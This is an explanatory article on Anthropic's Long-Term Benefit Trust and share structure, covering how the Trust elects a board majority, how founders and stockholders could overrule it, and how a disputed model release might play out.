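# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: Oversight Without a Financial Stake

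## What is the Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees that elects a majority of the board of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. The trustees choose four of the company's seven directors through one special share, the Class T share, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The share carries no right to profits or to the proceeds from a sale of the company. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company and no part in its profits.

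Owners normally control a company, on the theory that people whose money is at risk will watch it most closely. Anthropic instead lets trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of its board, so that they have nothing to gain from a higher share price if profit and public safety ever conflict. Having no stake may let the trustees judge more freely, but it may also make them easier to ignore. Their control is also limited, since they do not manage the company and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes on most other matters.

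### Votes and money

A corporation's shareholders elect a board of directors but do not run the company themselves. The board appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires everyone else together with the other senior managers. Whoever chooses a majority of the board therefore has an indirect say in who runs the company. Directors make their own decisions once in office, and an elector who dislikes those decisions can usually do no more than replace the directors.

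When Anthropic presented the Trust to the public in September 2023, it listed the ways ordinary corporate governance ties directors to shareholders. Shareholders elect and remove directors and can sue them for breach of duty. Companies also often pay directors in shares, so directors gain and lose money along with the other shareholders. Anthropic left aside the long legal debate over whether directors may also serve customers or the public. It argued that, whatever the law permits, all these mechanisms push directors towards shareholders' financial interests.

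An ordinary share gives its owner voting rights, which help decide who runs the company, and economic rights, which are a claim on its profits and on its value in a sale. If a company with 100 ordinary shares pays out $1 million of profit, an investor with 60 shares receives $600,000 and can elect the whole board with 60% of the votes. An investor with the other 40 shares receives $400,000 but can't elect any directors. A company can also separate voting rights from economic rights.

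Now suppose the company creates one extra share, with no claim on profits but the right to elect three of the five directors, and gives it to an outsider. The two investors still collect $600,000 and $400,000, but the larger investor now elects only two directors. The outsider doesn't gain or lose money when the company's value changes.

The company could go further and give its founders a share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, which fills the two remaining seats and settles most other shareholder business. The 100 ordinary shares would then split the other 49.9%, leaving the larger investor's 60 shares with just under 30%. That investor would still receive 60% of the profits but could no longer be sure of electing any directors.

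Anthropic has done both of these things. It has also issued shares that carry a financial stake but no votes. On Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, Amazon owns about 14.6% of the company's stock, before counting some extra shares that the banks sold. Amazon holds that stock in a class with no vote on general matters, so it has no part in choosing the board. The Trust elects a majority of the board but has no claim on the company's value.

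### A duty to balance

The Trust adds to a corporate structure that already requires directors to consider more than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that Delaware, the legal home of most large listed American companies, introduced in 2013. Directors of an ordinary corporation must act in the best interests of the company, while those of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, gives Anthropic's public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

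A duty to balance gives directors wide discretion. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, Anthropic told investors that the law protects its directors from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests. It also warned that they might not settle a conflict in the shareholders' favour. Outside checks are limited. A public benefit corporation must report on its progress towards its mission at least once every two years, but Delaware requires no independent audit. Shareholders can sue a board that neglects the mission if they own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, alone or as a group. At the price of Anthropic's public offering, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, which an investment fund could easily hold. The customers, workers and members of the public whose interests the directors must weigh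 have no such right. Delaware courts have decided very few cases about public benefit corporations, though in 2026 a judge there ruled that, unlike an ordinary corporation, one that is up for sale need not take the highest reasonable price.

OpenAI's operating business is also a public benefit corporation, but its October 2025 charter requires the board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have a general duty to weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit.

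Anthropic's legal form protects directors who put the public ahead of profit but does little to make other directors do so. Anthropic made the same criticism in 2023, saying that the form allows directors to weigh public interests but does not make them accountable to anyone except stockholders or give them a reason to consider those interests. The company responded by creating the Trust, which it described as in effect "a different kind of stockholder" that would elect directors with the public benefit in mind.

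The Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, and its trustees hold property to advance a stated aim. Here the property is the Class T share. The fullest early description is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. Morley teaches law at Yale, and Berger and Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three helped design and draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their account is informed but not independent.

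Lawyers describing the Trust explain that its purpose mirrors the company's. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances its pursuit of profit, including stockholders' returns, with its mission and the interests of those it affects. Nothing in the purpose as the lawyers describe it tells the trustees to put safety first in every case, though people tend to discuss the Trust as a safety watchdog. Because a purpose cannot sue, a purpose trust needs somebody to enforce it, and the trust agreement gave that role to the company itself and to certain groups of its stockholders.

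### The problem the founders wanted to solve

Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI because they were concerned that it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Like OpenAI, the new company needed very large sums of money to build advanced models. Its investors would expect a return and, under the ordinary rules, would elect the board.

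Anthropic's published reasoning for the Trust rests on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can often bargain for terms that reflect their costs, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance serves the public worse as the costs that fall on it grow, and that AI might produce larger externalities than any earlier technology. These could include risks to national security, widespread economic disruption and even threats to humanity as a whole, alongside very large benefits to health and safety.

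Governments usually deal with externalities by passing laws. The founders thought that laws and social norms had not kept up with AI, so they looked for a remedy inside the company. The weak point of their argument is that this remedy gives the public no more say than it had before. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and sitting trustees have chosen their successors since then. The public has to rely on their judgement and good faith, and one of the main reasons to do so is that the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

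Anthropic intended the Trust for extreme events in which commercial success and public benefit might conflict. For most everyday decisions, it held, the two support each other, because safety research requires the most advanced models, which are expensive. Morley and colleagues attribute the same belief to the founders. Anthropic's example of a conflict was a leadership with good reason to test a new model carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure it against theft by a hostile state, instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. If the Trust matters only in such rare emergencies, it is hard to assess from outside, because a long quiet period could mean that it works well or that it does nothing.

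### From committee to trust

The idea for the Trust dates to Anthropic's first major round of outside funding. Anthropic announced this Series A in May 2021, raising $124 million from investors led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*. The investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would eventually elect directors, so investors knew from the start that they would not always choose the whole board.

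The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time before then to redo the design and look for suitable trustees. Lawyers from Wilson Sonsini, Yale and Harvard helped rework the legal structure and "red team" it, which means attacking a plan to find its weak spots.

The new version took effect at the close of the Series C, the $450 million round of May 2023 whose investors included Google and Spark Capital. Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock and gave all of it to the Trust. It also created a board seat for Series C and later investors, guaranteeing them a voice at the same time as they agreed to lose the majority later.

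The Trust's power was to grow in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised set amounts of money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. It said it went slowly because a young company may work best with few people to consult, and because checks matter more as a company's effects on society grow. Going slowly also left time to correct mistakes. According to Zinner, the Trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

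Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023 and called it an experiment, saying it was not yet ready to offer the design as an example for others. Morley and colleagues likewise wrote of a "modest experiment". An experiment like this will probably need repair, but a safeguard that the company can easily undo gives little protection in a crisis. Anthropic compromised by letting a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and by raising the required majority as the Trust grew stronger.

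### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and the public offering raised about $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to sell extra shares, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). About $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing stockholders who sold. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price, bringing the total to about $119.5 billion. It was the largest stock-market debut on record. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, WGCU reported, and the offering and private sale valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

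With the listing came a new charter and five classes of common stock:

- Class A: the shares on public sale, with full economic rights and one vote each, and together 49.9% of the general vote.
- Class N: economic rights equal to those of Class A, and a vote only where the law demands one; the holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.
- Class T: a single share, which the Trust holds, with the power to elect and remove a majority of the board and no economic rights.
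- Class F: a single share, which the co-founders' company (Founder LLC) holds, with 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights.
- Class E: shares for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights.

The Class T entry has changed slightly since 2023, when the lawyers who drafted the Trust noted that its shares carried a very small financial claim. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Anthropic merged those shares into one through a 1-for-1,000 reverse split in September 2026. The remaining share has no economic rights.

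Three of the five classes now carry votes but no economic rights, and only the trustees must own none of the company to hold theirs. Each of the seven co-founders held more than 240 million Class A shares before the offering, counting certain stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That comes to about $20 billion each at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so and keep their majority of the general vote because the Class F share's 50.1% does not depend on how much other stock they own. Employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so they too have, or have had, a stake in the company.

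## What can the Trust do with its Class T share?

The Class T share lets the Trust choose and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The Trust also gets advance notice of certain major decisions and can offer advice, but these rights are much weaker. If the trustees disagree with the company, they depend on directors who may not share their view, and their strongest remedy is to replace those directors.

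### Who elects the seven directors

Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that shareholders elect the three directors not chosen by the Trust in a general vote. The co-founders can fill those seats on their own because their Class F share carries a majority of that vote. Each co-founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express.

The listing changed who elects three of the directors but left the Trust with its four seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood in early October. Holders of common stock elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now fills all three seats, so outside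 investors no longer have a seat that they alone control.

A Class T director votes on every subject that comes to the board, from safety testing to executive pay, so the four seats matter more than the share's narrow wording suggests. The Trust has no vote on mergers or other matters put to shareholders generally. But Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger or a charter change before shareholders vote on it, and the board also decides when to issue new stock. Four Class T directors voting together could block any of these actions.

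The power to remove directors matters as much as the power to elect them, because without it a director could ignore the trustees until the term ended. Delaware law generally lets shareholders remove a director without giving a reason. Where one class of stock elects a director, only the holders of that class can do so. Anthropic qualified the Trust's authority slightly in its registration statement, writing that the Trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove the Class T directors.

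At least one exception applies. According to Zinner's chart of the board, one of the four seats needs an additional approval, but the chart does not name the approver. If the co-founders or the other directors must approve the choice, the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority. An approver with no ties to management would constrain the Trust much less.

The Trust may face other limits. In October 2026 the charter implied that the Trust was a party to a voting agreement, which, as loops pointed out, could commit the trustees to choosing directors in certain ways. Anthropic had not published that agreement. It had also not published the agreement that governs the Trust, so outsiders could not check how the trustees must vote among themselves when they use the share.

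The election rules will change if most of the co-founders leave. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. Public shareholders would then have the deciding vote on the three general seats.

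At that point the board would also split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to a Reuters report that KSL published. Companies use staggered terms to slow down hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at one annual meeting. The terms could also slow down the Trust, because Delaware shareholders can remove members of a staggered board only for serious misconduct or a similar cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Whether the trustees could dismiss a Class T director over a disagreement would then depend on the wording of Anthropic's charter.

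### How the Trust gained its majority

The last planned increase in the Trust's board seats, from two of five to three, was due on what Anthropic's early charter called the Final Phase-In Date. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 article on the website AI Lab Watch, set out the seats and dates, and a reader's comment on it quoted the definition. The date would be the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The fixed date is four years after the Series C, which matches the time limit in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

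The money came in long before the time ran out. The Final Phase-In Date fell in November 2024, which gives these steps:

| From | Directors the Trust could elect | Share of the board |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| February 2026 | 4 of 7 | 57% |

The right to elect a majority therefore arose in November 2024, about two and a half years before the deadline. The February 2026 change preserved that majority on a board that had grown from five seats to seven. With only three seats on the larger board, the Trust's share would have dropped to 43%. The trustees filled the seats much later than they gained the right to do so.

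Directors who wanted to keep the Trust in the minority could have delayed the funding trigger. The eight months began only when the board determined that the company had reached $6 billion, and at the time the Trust could elect just one of the five directors. The fixed date limited how long the board could wait, and there is no sign that it delayed. Counting back eight months from November 2024 puts the board's decision in about March 2024, when Amazon invested another $2.75 billion.

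### Advance notice and advice

The Trust also has a right to advance notice of some decisions. In 2023 Morley and colleagues described these as key board actions that might materially affect the company's business or organisation. Two triggers have since become public. Anthropic had to give notice before transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else, as loops found, and before a majority of its shares changed hands.

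From July 2024, the early charter required five calendar days' notice to the trustees of any sale or transfer of stock carrying at least 50% of the total voting power. Anthropic could therefore have sold stock with 49% of the votes without telling them. The AI Lab Watch article suggested that 2% might be a better threshold, though its author acknowledged not knowing how much trouble this would cause the company. The cover of the registration statement summarises the new share classes but does not mention notice rights, so their form under the listing charter is uncertain.

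Five days' notice gives the trustees time to act, but they cannot veto a transfer. To stop one, they would have to persuade the board or change its members, and five days is not long for either. They could meet and remove a director in that time, but finding a good replacement would be hard unless they had one ready.

The Trust also has a broader, less formal advisory role. When Anthropic announced one of the newer trustees, it said that the Trust advises the board and the company's leaders on increasing the benefits of AI and reducing its risks. When it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, it called the Trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. That description is fair only if it includes the Trust's indirect influence through the board, because the trustees can advise against deploying a model but the directors and managers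 can reject the advice.

The trustees can remove a Class T director, so that director has more reason to listen to their advice than to an outside panel's. So does a chief executive who needs the director's support. The trustees may get a good part of their influence this way without ever using the share, and outsiders would see little of it.

### Why Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company"

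Nasdaq calls a listed company "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing its directors. Most listed companies must have a majority of independent directors, meaning people without close ties to management. Independent directors must also set executives' pay and choose or recommend candidates for the board. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from these rules because the controlling shareholder can decide these matters anyway. Controlled companies must still have an independent audit committee to oversee their accounts.

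Reuters attributed Anthropic's status to the Trust's power over the board. The company uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, where a company executive could not normally sit.

The exemption suits an ordinary controlled company, such as one where a family owns most of the stock and wants its own people on the committees. At Anthropic, the controlling shareholder should be independent of management, yet its control allows a senior manager to join a committee that would otherwise consist of outsiders. The effect on elections is probably small, because the Trust chooses the Class T directors and the co-founders can already decide the other three seats. But the committee receives advance notice of new trustees, as Zinner notes, so the company's president can learn about them before they take office.

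### What the Trust cannot do directly

The Trust cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, president or any other employee, even once it elects three of five directors, a company spokesperson told TheWrap in December 2023 for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit likewise read the 2026 prospectus as giving the Trust authority through the membership of the board.

The spokesperson's answer was accurate but left out the indirect route, in which directors elected by the Trust vote to dismiss the chief executive. The interview took place two weeks after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. TheWrap asked Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, whether something similar could happen at Anthropic, and she thought it could.

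A rule in the charter may have made this route harder for a time. It let Anthropic require, for matters listed in a private agreement with investors, the approval of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the directors. Three of five directors make 60%, so the Trust's three could not have met that requirement alone. The list was secret, and it is unknown whether it included dismissing the chief executive. The rule was no longer in the charter by October 2026, according to loops, who thought the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

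The Trust also cannot block a model's release on its own authority, unlike OpenAI's safety committee. That decision belongs to Anthropic's managers and, if it reaches them, its directors. The trustees can recommend a stricter safety rule, but it takes effect only if the company adopts it.

The trustees' access to information is less clear. Delaware law lets a shareholder inspect certain company records for a proper purpose and go to court if the company refuses, but the process is slow. Directors have much wider access. Unless the unpublished trust agreement gives the trustees more, they have no general right to see internal documents and would depend on what managers choose to show them and what Class T directors may properly share.

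This could be a serious problem in an emergency. The trustees might have to decide whether to replace a director over a disputed safety test while knowing less about the test than the director does. Regular, detailed briefings from managers could help, but they would not give the trustees a right to check what the managers say.

### A contested release, step by step

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in 30 days, and the trustees conclude that it needs three more months of testing. All seven directors are in office. Two of the four Class T directors agree with the trustees. The other two and the three directors elected by the general vote want to go ahead, so the board favours release by five votes to two. The times below are estimates.

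The trustees first have to learn about the problem. The right to notice of a model transfer may not help, because in a normal release the model stays on servers Anthropic controls and customers send requests to it. The trustees would more likely hear about the dispute from managers or from a Class T director. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members Reuters named in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic announced Narasimhan as an appointee of the Trust, and loops infers by elimination that the Trust elected Liddell too.

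The trustees then try persuasion, which might take up to a week. They can put their case to the chief executive, the whole board or the two Class T directors who disagree with them. If both of those directors change their minds, the board votes four to three for a delay and the matter ends. The trustees cannot order them to change their votes. Delaware law expects directors to use their own judgement on behalf of the company, and these two may have studied the test results and honestly concluded that the model is safe.

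If persuasion fails, the trustees can remove the two directors. They must first agree among themselves, which may not be easy because one of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus, and four people can split evenly. The removal itself might take a day or two, since the Trust holds the only Class T share and Delaware lets shareholders act by written consent instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. A listed company must announce a director's departure within four business days, and investors would soon ask why half of the Class T directors had gone.

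Removal alone would not stop the release. The directors who favour it would still outnumber those who want a delay, and the trustees would need two new directors to reverse the result:

| State of the Class T seats | Votes to delay | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four filled, two directors agree with the trustees | 2 | 5 | Release |
| Two directors removed, neither replaced | 2 | 3 | Release |
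| Two directors removed, one replaced | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Two directors removed, both replaced | 4 | 3 | Delay |

Replacing directors is likely to take the longest. If suitable people have already agreed to serve, the trustees could elect them on the day they remove the old directors. If not, they must find candidates who have no conflicts of interest and are willing to join a board during a public fight. An ordinary search can take months. Jay Kreps, a Class T director, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had still not filled his seat by 7 October. The trustees would presumably move faster in an emergency, but they might still need several weeks.

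The new board then has to meet and vote. The new directors should look at the evidence themselves, because a director who merely follows instructions from the people who elected them risks breaching a duty to the company. Their review could take a few days, or longer for a complicated safety dispute, and they might conclude that the model is safe. The trustees can choose people who take risks seriously, but they can't be sure how those people will vote.

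If the trustees have replacements ready, the whole process might take two or three weeks, just within the 30 days. Otherwise, Anthropic would probably release the model before the new board could meet. The trustees would do better to remove directors early, even though the evidence would be weaker, or to always keep a list of candidates.

A vacant seat could make the plan fail even if every Class T director agreed with the trustees. On the board as it stood in early October 2026, with three directors elected by the Trust and three by other shareholders, the Class T directors could at best have tied a vote. The board could also be left split three to three if one of the removed directors had held the seat that needs an additional approval, because the approver could delay or refuse the replacement.

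A tied motion normally fails, so the effect of a tie depends on what the board is voting on. If managers already have authority to release the model, a tied vote on delaying it changes nothing. If the release needs the board's approval, a tied vote would block it. Under the charter in force before the listing, however, the chief executive could break a tie with an extra vote, so he could approve the release in the second case too.

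The chief executive could use the extra vote only if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Owning a large amount of Anthropic stock would probably not count as a conflict in a vote on a product release, since other shareholders have the same interest in the company's value. He would almost certainly have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would fail anyway.

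Anthropic's charters of March 2025 and early October 2026 both gave the chief executive a tie-breaking vote, but it is uncertain whether the charter it adopted on going public does the same. The cover of the registration statement does not mention a tie-break, though a short summary might leave it out. Delaware law requires any extra vote for a director to appear in the charter, so the company could not have kept the tie-break through a private agreement. If the tie-break remains, one missing Class T director is enough to give the chief executive the deciding vote on a disputed release. Otherwise, a three-to-three split leaves existing decisions in place.

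Even a four-to-three vote for delay would not quite settle the matter. The board would tell the chief executive to hold the model back, and could dismiss him if he refused. The co-founders, with employees' votes, could also try to overrule the Trust, a power that thezvi identifies in the registration statement. If the new directors took office only after the release, they could still order Anthropic to withdraw the model, because it would be running on servers the company controls, but they could not undo harm that users had already done with it.

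## Who can overrule the Trust or hold it to its purpose?

Since 2023, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders has been able to take away the trustees' power to replace directors. The listing moved this control over the Trust away from investors and towards the seven co-founders. On thezvi's reading of the registration statement, the co-founders can overrule the Trust if employees vote with them. Checks on trustees who neglect the Trust's purpose are weaker, because only the company and some of its stockholders have the right to sue them.

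### The failsafe in the early charter

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, because after that the trustees would be negotiating with directors they had chosen. Finally, a supermajority of the stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent, a provision the drafters called a kind of failsafe.

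The same rules covered the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. Otherwise, a group that lost under one document could have tried again under another with weaker rules.

The drafters gave no percentages. These became public in 2024 through *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, whose author had obtained the charter from the State of Delaware. Stockholders could either win a single vote of all the voting stock or win three separate group votes. Both routes became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority:

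| Vote | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single vote: all voting stock | 75% | 85% |
| Group vote: founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| Group vote: Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | 50% |
| Group vote: other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | 75% |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the founders held 30% of the votes, the Series A investors 10%, other preferred investors 40%, and employees and others 20%. Before November 2025, just over half of each of the first three groups, or about 40% of all votes, could have changed the Trust. From November 2025, a change would have taken 57.5%. Anthropic had told the public that a change would take "sufficiently large supermajorities", which the article's author thought was an odd description, and a misleading one if it referred to the charter.

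Each group could block the group route by refusing its consent, so the founders had a veto, and so did the investors in the 2021 Series A, which Jaan Tallinn led. The single vote could in principle bypass both, but only if the objectors held less than a quarter of the votes, a limit later lowered to 15%.

The charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve a change, which means four directors out of five. While the Trust elected only one director, the other four could approve a change by themselves. Once it elected three, at least two of them had to agree. If the rule carried over to the seven-seat board, six directors would have to agree, including at least three of the four Class T directors. The trustees could also remove a Class T director who planned to vote for a change.

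It is hard to see how stockholders could act alone if they also needed directors whom the Trust had elected. The article's author noticed that, on one reading, the charter barred Anthropic from weakening the Trust's position while the Class T stock existed, which would have made the failsafe useless. The author thought this reading seemed crazy and suspected a misunderstanding.

The explanation may be that the failsafe was in a different document. In the charter of early October 2026, loops found no provision for other stockholders to overrule the Trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary share required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. Delaware law also gives a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, and the Trust is the only holder of Class T stock. From this, loops concluded that any way to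 dismantle the Trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement, which presumably lets some large majority of stockholders dissolve the Trust.

Stockholders would then change the Trust instead of the share it holds. If they could replace the trustees, for example, the new trustees could agree to give up the share. The charter's protections would then matter much less, and outsiders could not tell how high the real threshold for overruling the Trust was.

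### The charge that the Trust was powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post AI Lab Watch published before its author had seen the charter, argued that the public evidence fitted a Trust that was quite subordinate to stockholders and likely to lose its powers if it did anything they disliked. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to reach the supermajority. They might not have to vote, because trustees aware of the threat could avoid a fight.

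The most serious concern is that stockholders could influence trustees with threats, and it is very hard to test. An outsider could not tell whether trustees who never oppose the stockholders agree with them or are afraid of them.

The post's author also treated Anthropic's secrecy as evidence, seeing no good reason to write "a supermajority" instead of giving the percentage unless the percentage would look bad. This is a weaker argument, since companies often keep agreements with investors private out of habit. The figures in the charter turned out to be fairly low before November 2025 and much higher afterwards. After reading the charter, the author found no major problems and called this a small positive update, but still expected most of the stockholders' power over the Trust to come from the trust agreement.

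The charter largely answered the concern about Amazon and Google. Both routes excluded non-voting preferred stock, the kind the two companies held, so their billions of dollars in investment gave them no say over the Trust. The founders, other holders of common stock and investors with voting preferred stock held the votes.

Morley and colleagues had already defended the failsafe as a way to repair a new design and to protect stockholders against the trustees. AI Lab Watch partly agreed. It did not argue for giving the Trust as much power as possible, and it allowed that another group might have to step in if the Trust collapsed or acted illegitimately. It mainly objected that the public could not find out who that group was or how many votes it needed.

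After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024). That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise of real accountability to the public. Investors had some reason to worry if Class T directors could dismiss a chief executive and make it last, but the public had reason to doubt the Trust if stockholders could quickly undo the dismissal.

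One commenter on the AI Lab Watch post argued that few governance structures work well and outsiders can seldom tell which ones do. The commenter concluded that people should expect a new one to be mediocre until they see a lot of evidence otherwise, even if that evidence is hard for a company to provide. Another commenter distinguished a body that is weak by design from one that looks strong on paper but fails in practice. The charter's thresholds can help readers judge whether the Trust is weak by design, but they offer very little evidence of how it would work in practice.

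### Four founders can direct the Class F share

The old group votes could not continue in the same form after the listing, because two of the three groups held preferred stock, which normally converts into common stock when a company goes public. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, of which Class F has the most power in a general vote.

Founder LLC, the company that holds the Class F share, has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them directs the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) points out that any four can therefore cast the share's entire 50.1% of the general vote, even if the other three disagree. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called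 a co-founder, is not a member.

Founders of other technology companies often hold shares with ten votes each, and their voting power shrinks when they sell those shares or when the company issues many new ones. Class F, by contrast, carries 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. If the number of Class A shares doubled, an outside investor who bought none of the new ones would lose half of their voting power, but the founders' share would not change.

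CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* (September 2026) reports that the idea came from Palantir, a data-analysis company whose founders have a similar arrangement. It also says that three of Anthropic's seven founders would have to keep a minimum number of the company's shares for the arrangement to continue. This requirement would stop them from giving away all their stock.

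The co-founders also vote their own Class A shares. Financial Express lists holdings for them that total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. At $83 a share, a company worth $1.5 trillion has roughly 18 billion shares. Amazon holds 14.6% of these without a general vote, which leaves at most about 15.4 billion Class A shares. The founders hold about 11% of those, or about 1.6% each.

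The founders control roughly 56% of the general vote. They have 50.1% before their Class A shares are counted. At 1.6% for each of the seven founders, those shares make up about 11% of the class, and because the whole class carries only 49.9% of the vote, they add about 5.5%. The total would be a few points higher if Google and other partners hold a lot of non-voting stock, and slightly lower if the founders have not yet exercised their options.

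A founder may also keep some votes on stock he no longer owns. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities.

With 56% the founders can win any ordinary vote, but they would fall well short of the thresholds in the early charter. If Anthropic had kept a threshold of that kind for changes to the Trust, and counted it across the general vote, the founders would have needed this much help from other Class A shareholders:

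| Threshold | Votes needed beyond the founders' 56% | Share of all other Class A votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 11 points | 25% |
| 75% | 19 points | 44% |
| 85% | 29 points | 66% |

Many small shareholders never vote. If a threshold is a percentage of all shares, not only those voted, then not voting has the same effect as voting no. Under such a rule, the founders would find it difficult to reach 75% and nearly impossible to reach 85%.

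Outside shareholders have much less power than the founders at any threshold. They hold less than half of the general vote, so they cannot pass anything unless at least four co-founders agree. Investors could once hope to change the Trust with a large enough majority of their own, but that is no longer possible while the Class F share exists.

### What the employees' votes add

thezvi concludes from the registration statement that the founders and Anthropic's employees can together overrule the Trust, apparently without outside shareholders. Employees vote through their Class E shares. Anthropic limits these votes to certain matters, and overruling the Trust appears to be one of them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, likewise writes that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

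How much this weakens the Trust depends on how many employees have to agree. The founders could probably win most disputes if they needed only a bare majority of Class E votes, but if they needed three-quarters or more, a fairly small group of worried employees could stop them from overruling the trustees.

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, but their voting power is very unequal. Class E shares depend on charity pledges, so an early engineer who pledged a very large sum can outvote hundreds of recent recruits. Long-serving staff probably have the deciding votes, and they are also likely to know the founders well.

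There is good reason to doubt that employees would side with the trustees. They depend on the founders for their jobs, and many still own stock that they have not pledged. During the dispute at OpenAI, employees with valuable equity joined Microsoft and venture capital firms in pressing for Altman's return, according to Time. OpenAI's employees helped reverse the board's decision within five days without the formal vote that Anthropic's employees would have.

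On the other hand, people who have promised much of their wealth to charity have less reason to protect the share price. Some of them joined Anthropic because of its views on safety, and they may understand a disputed test better than the trustees. If Anthropic's researchers thought a model was dangerous, they could refuse to help the founders overrule the Trust, and the trustees' decision would stand.

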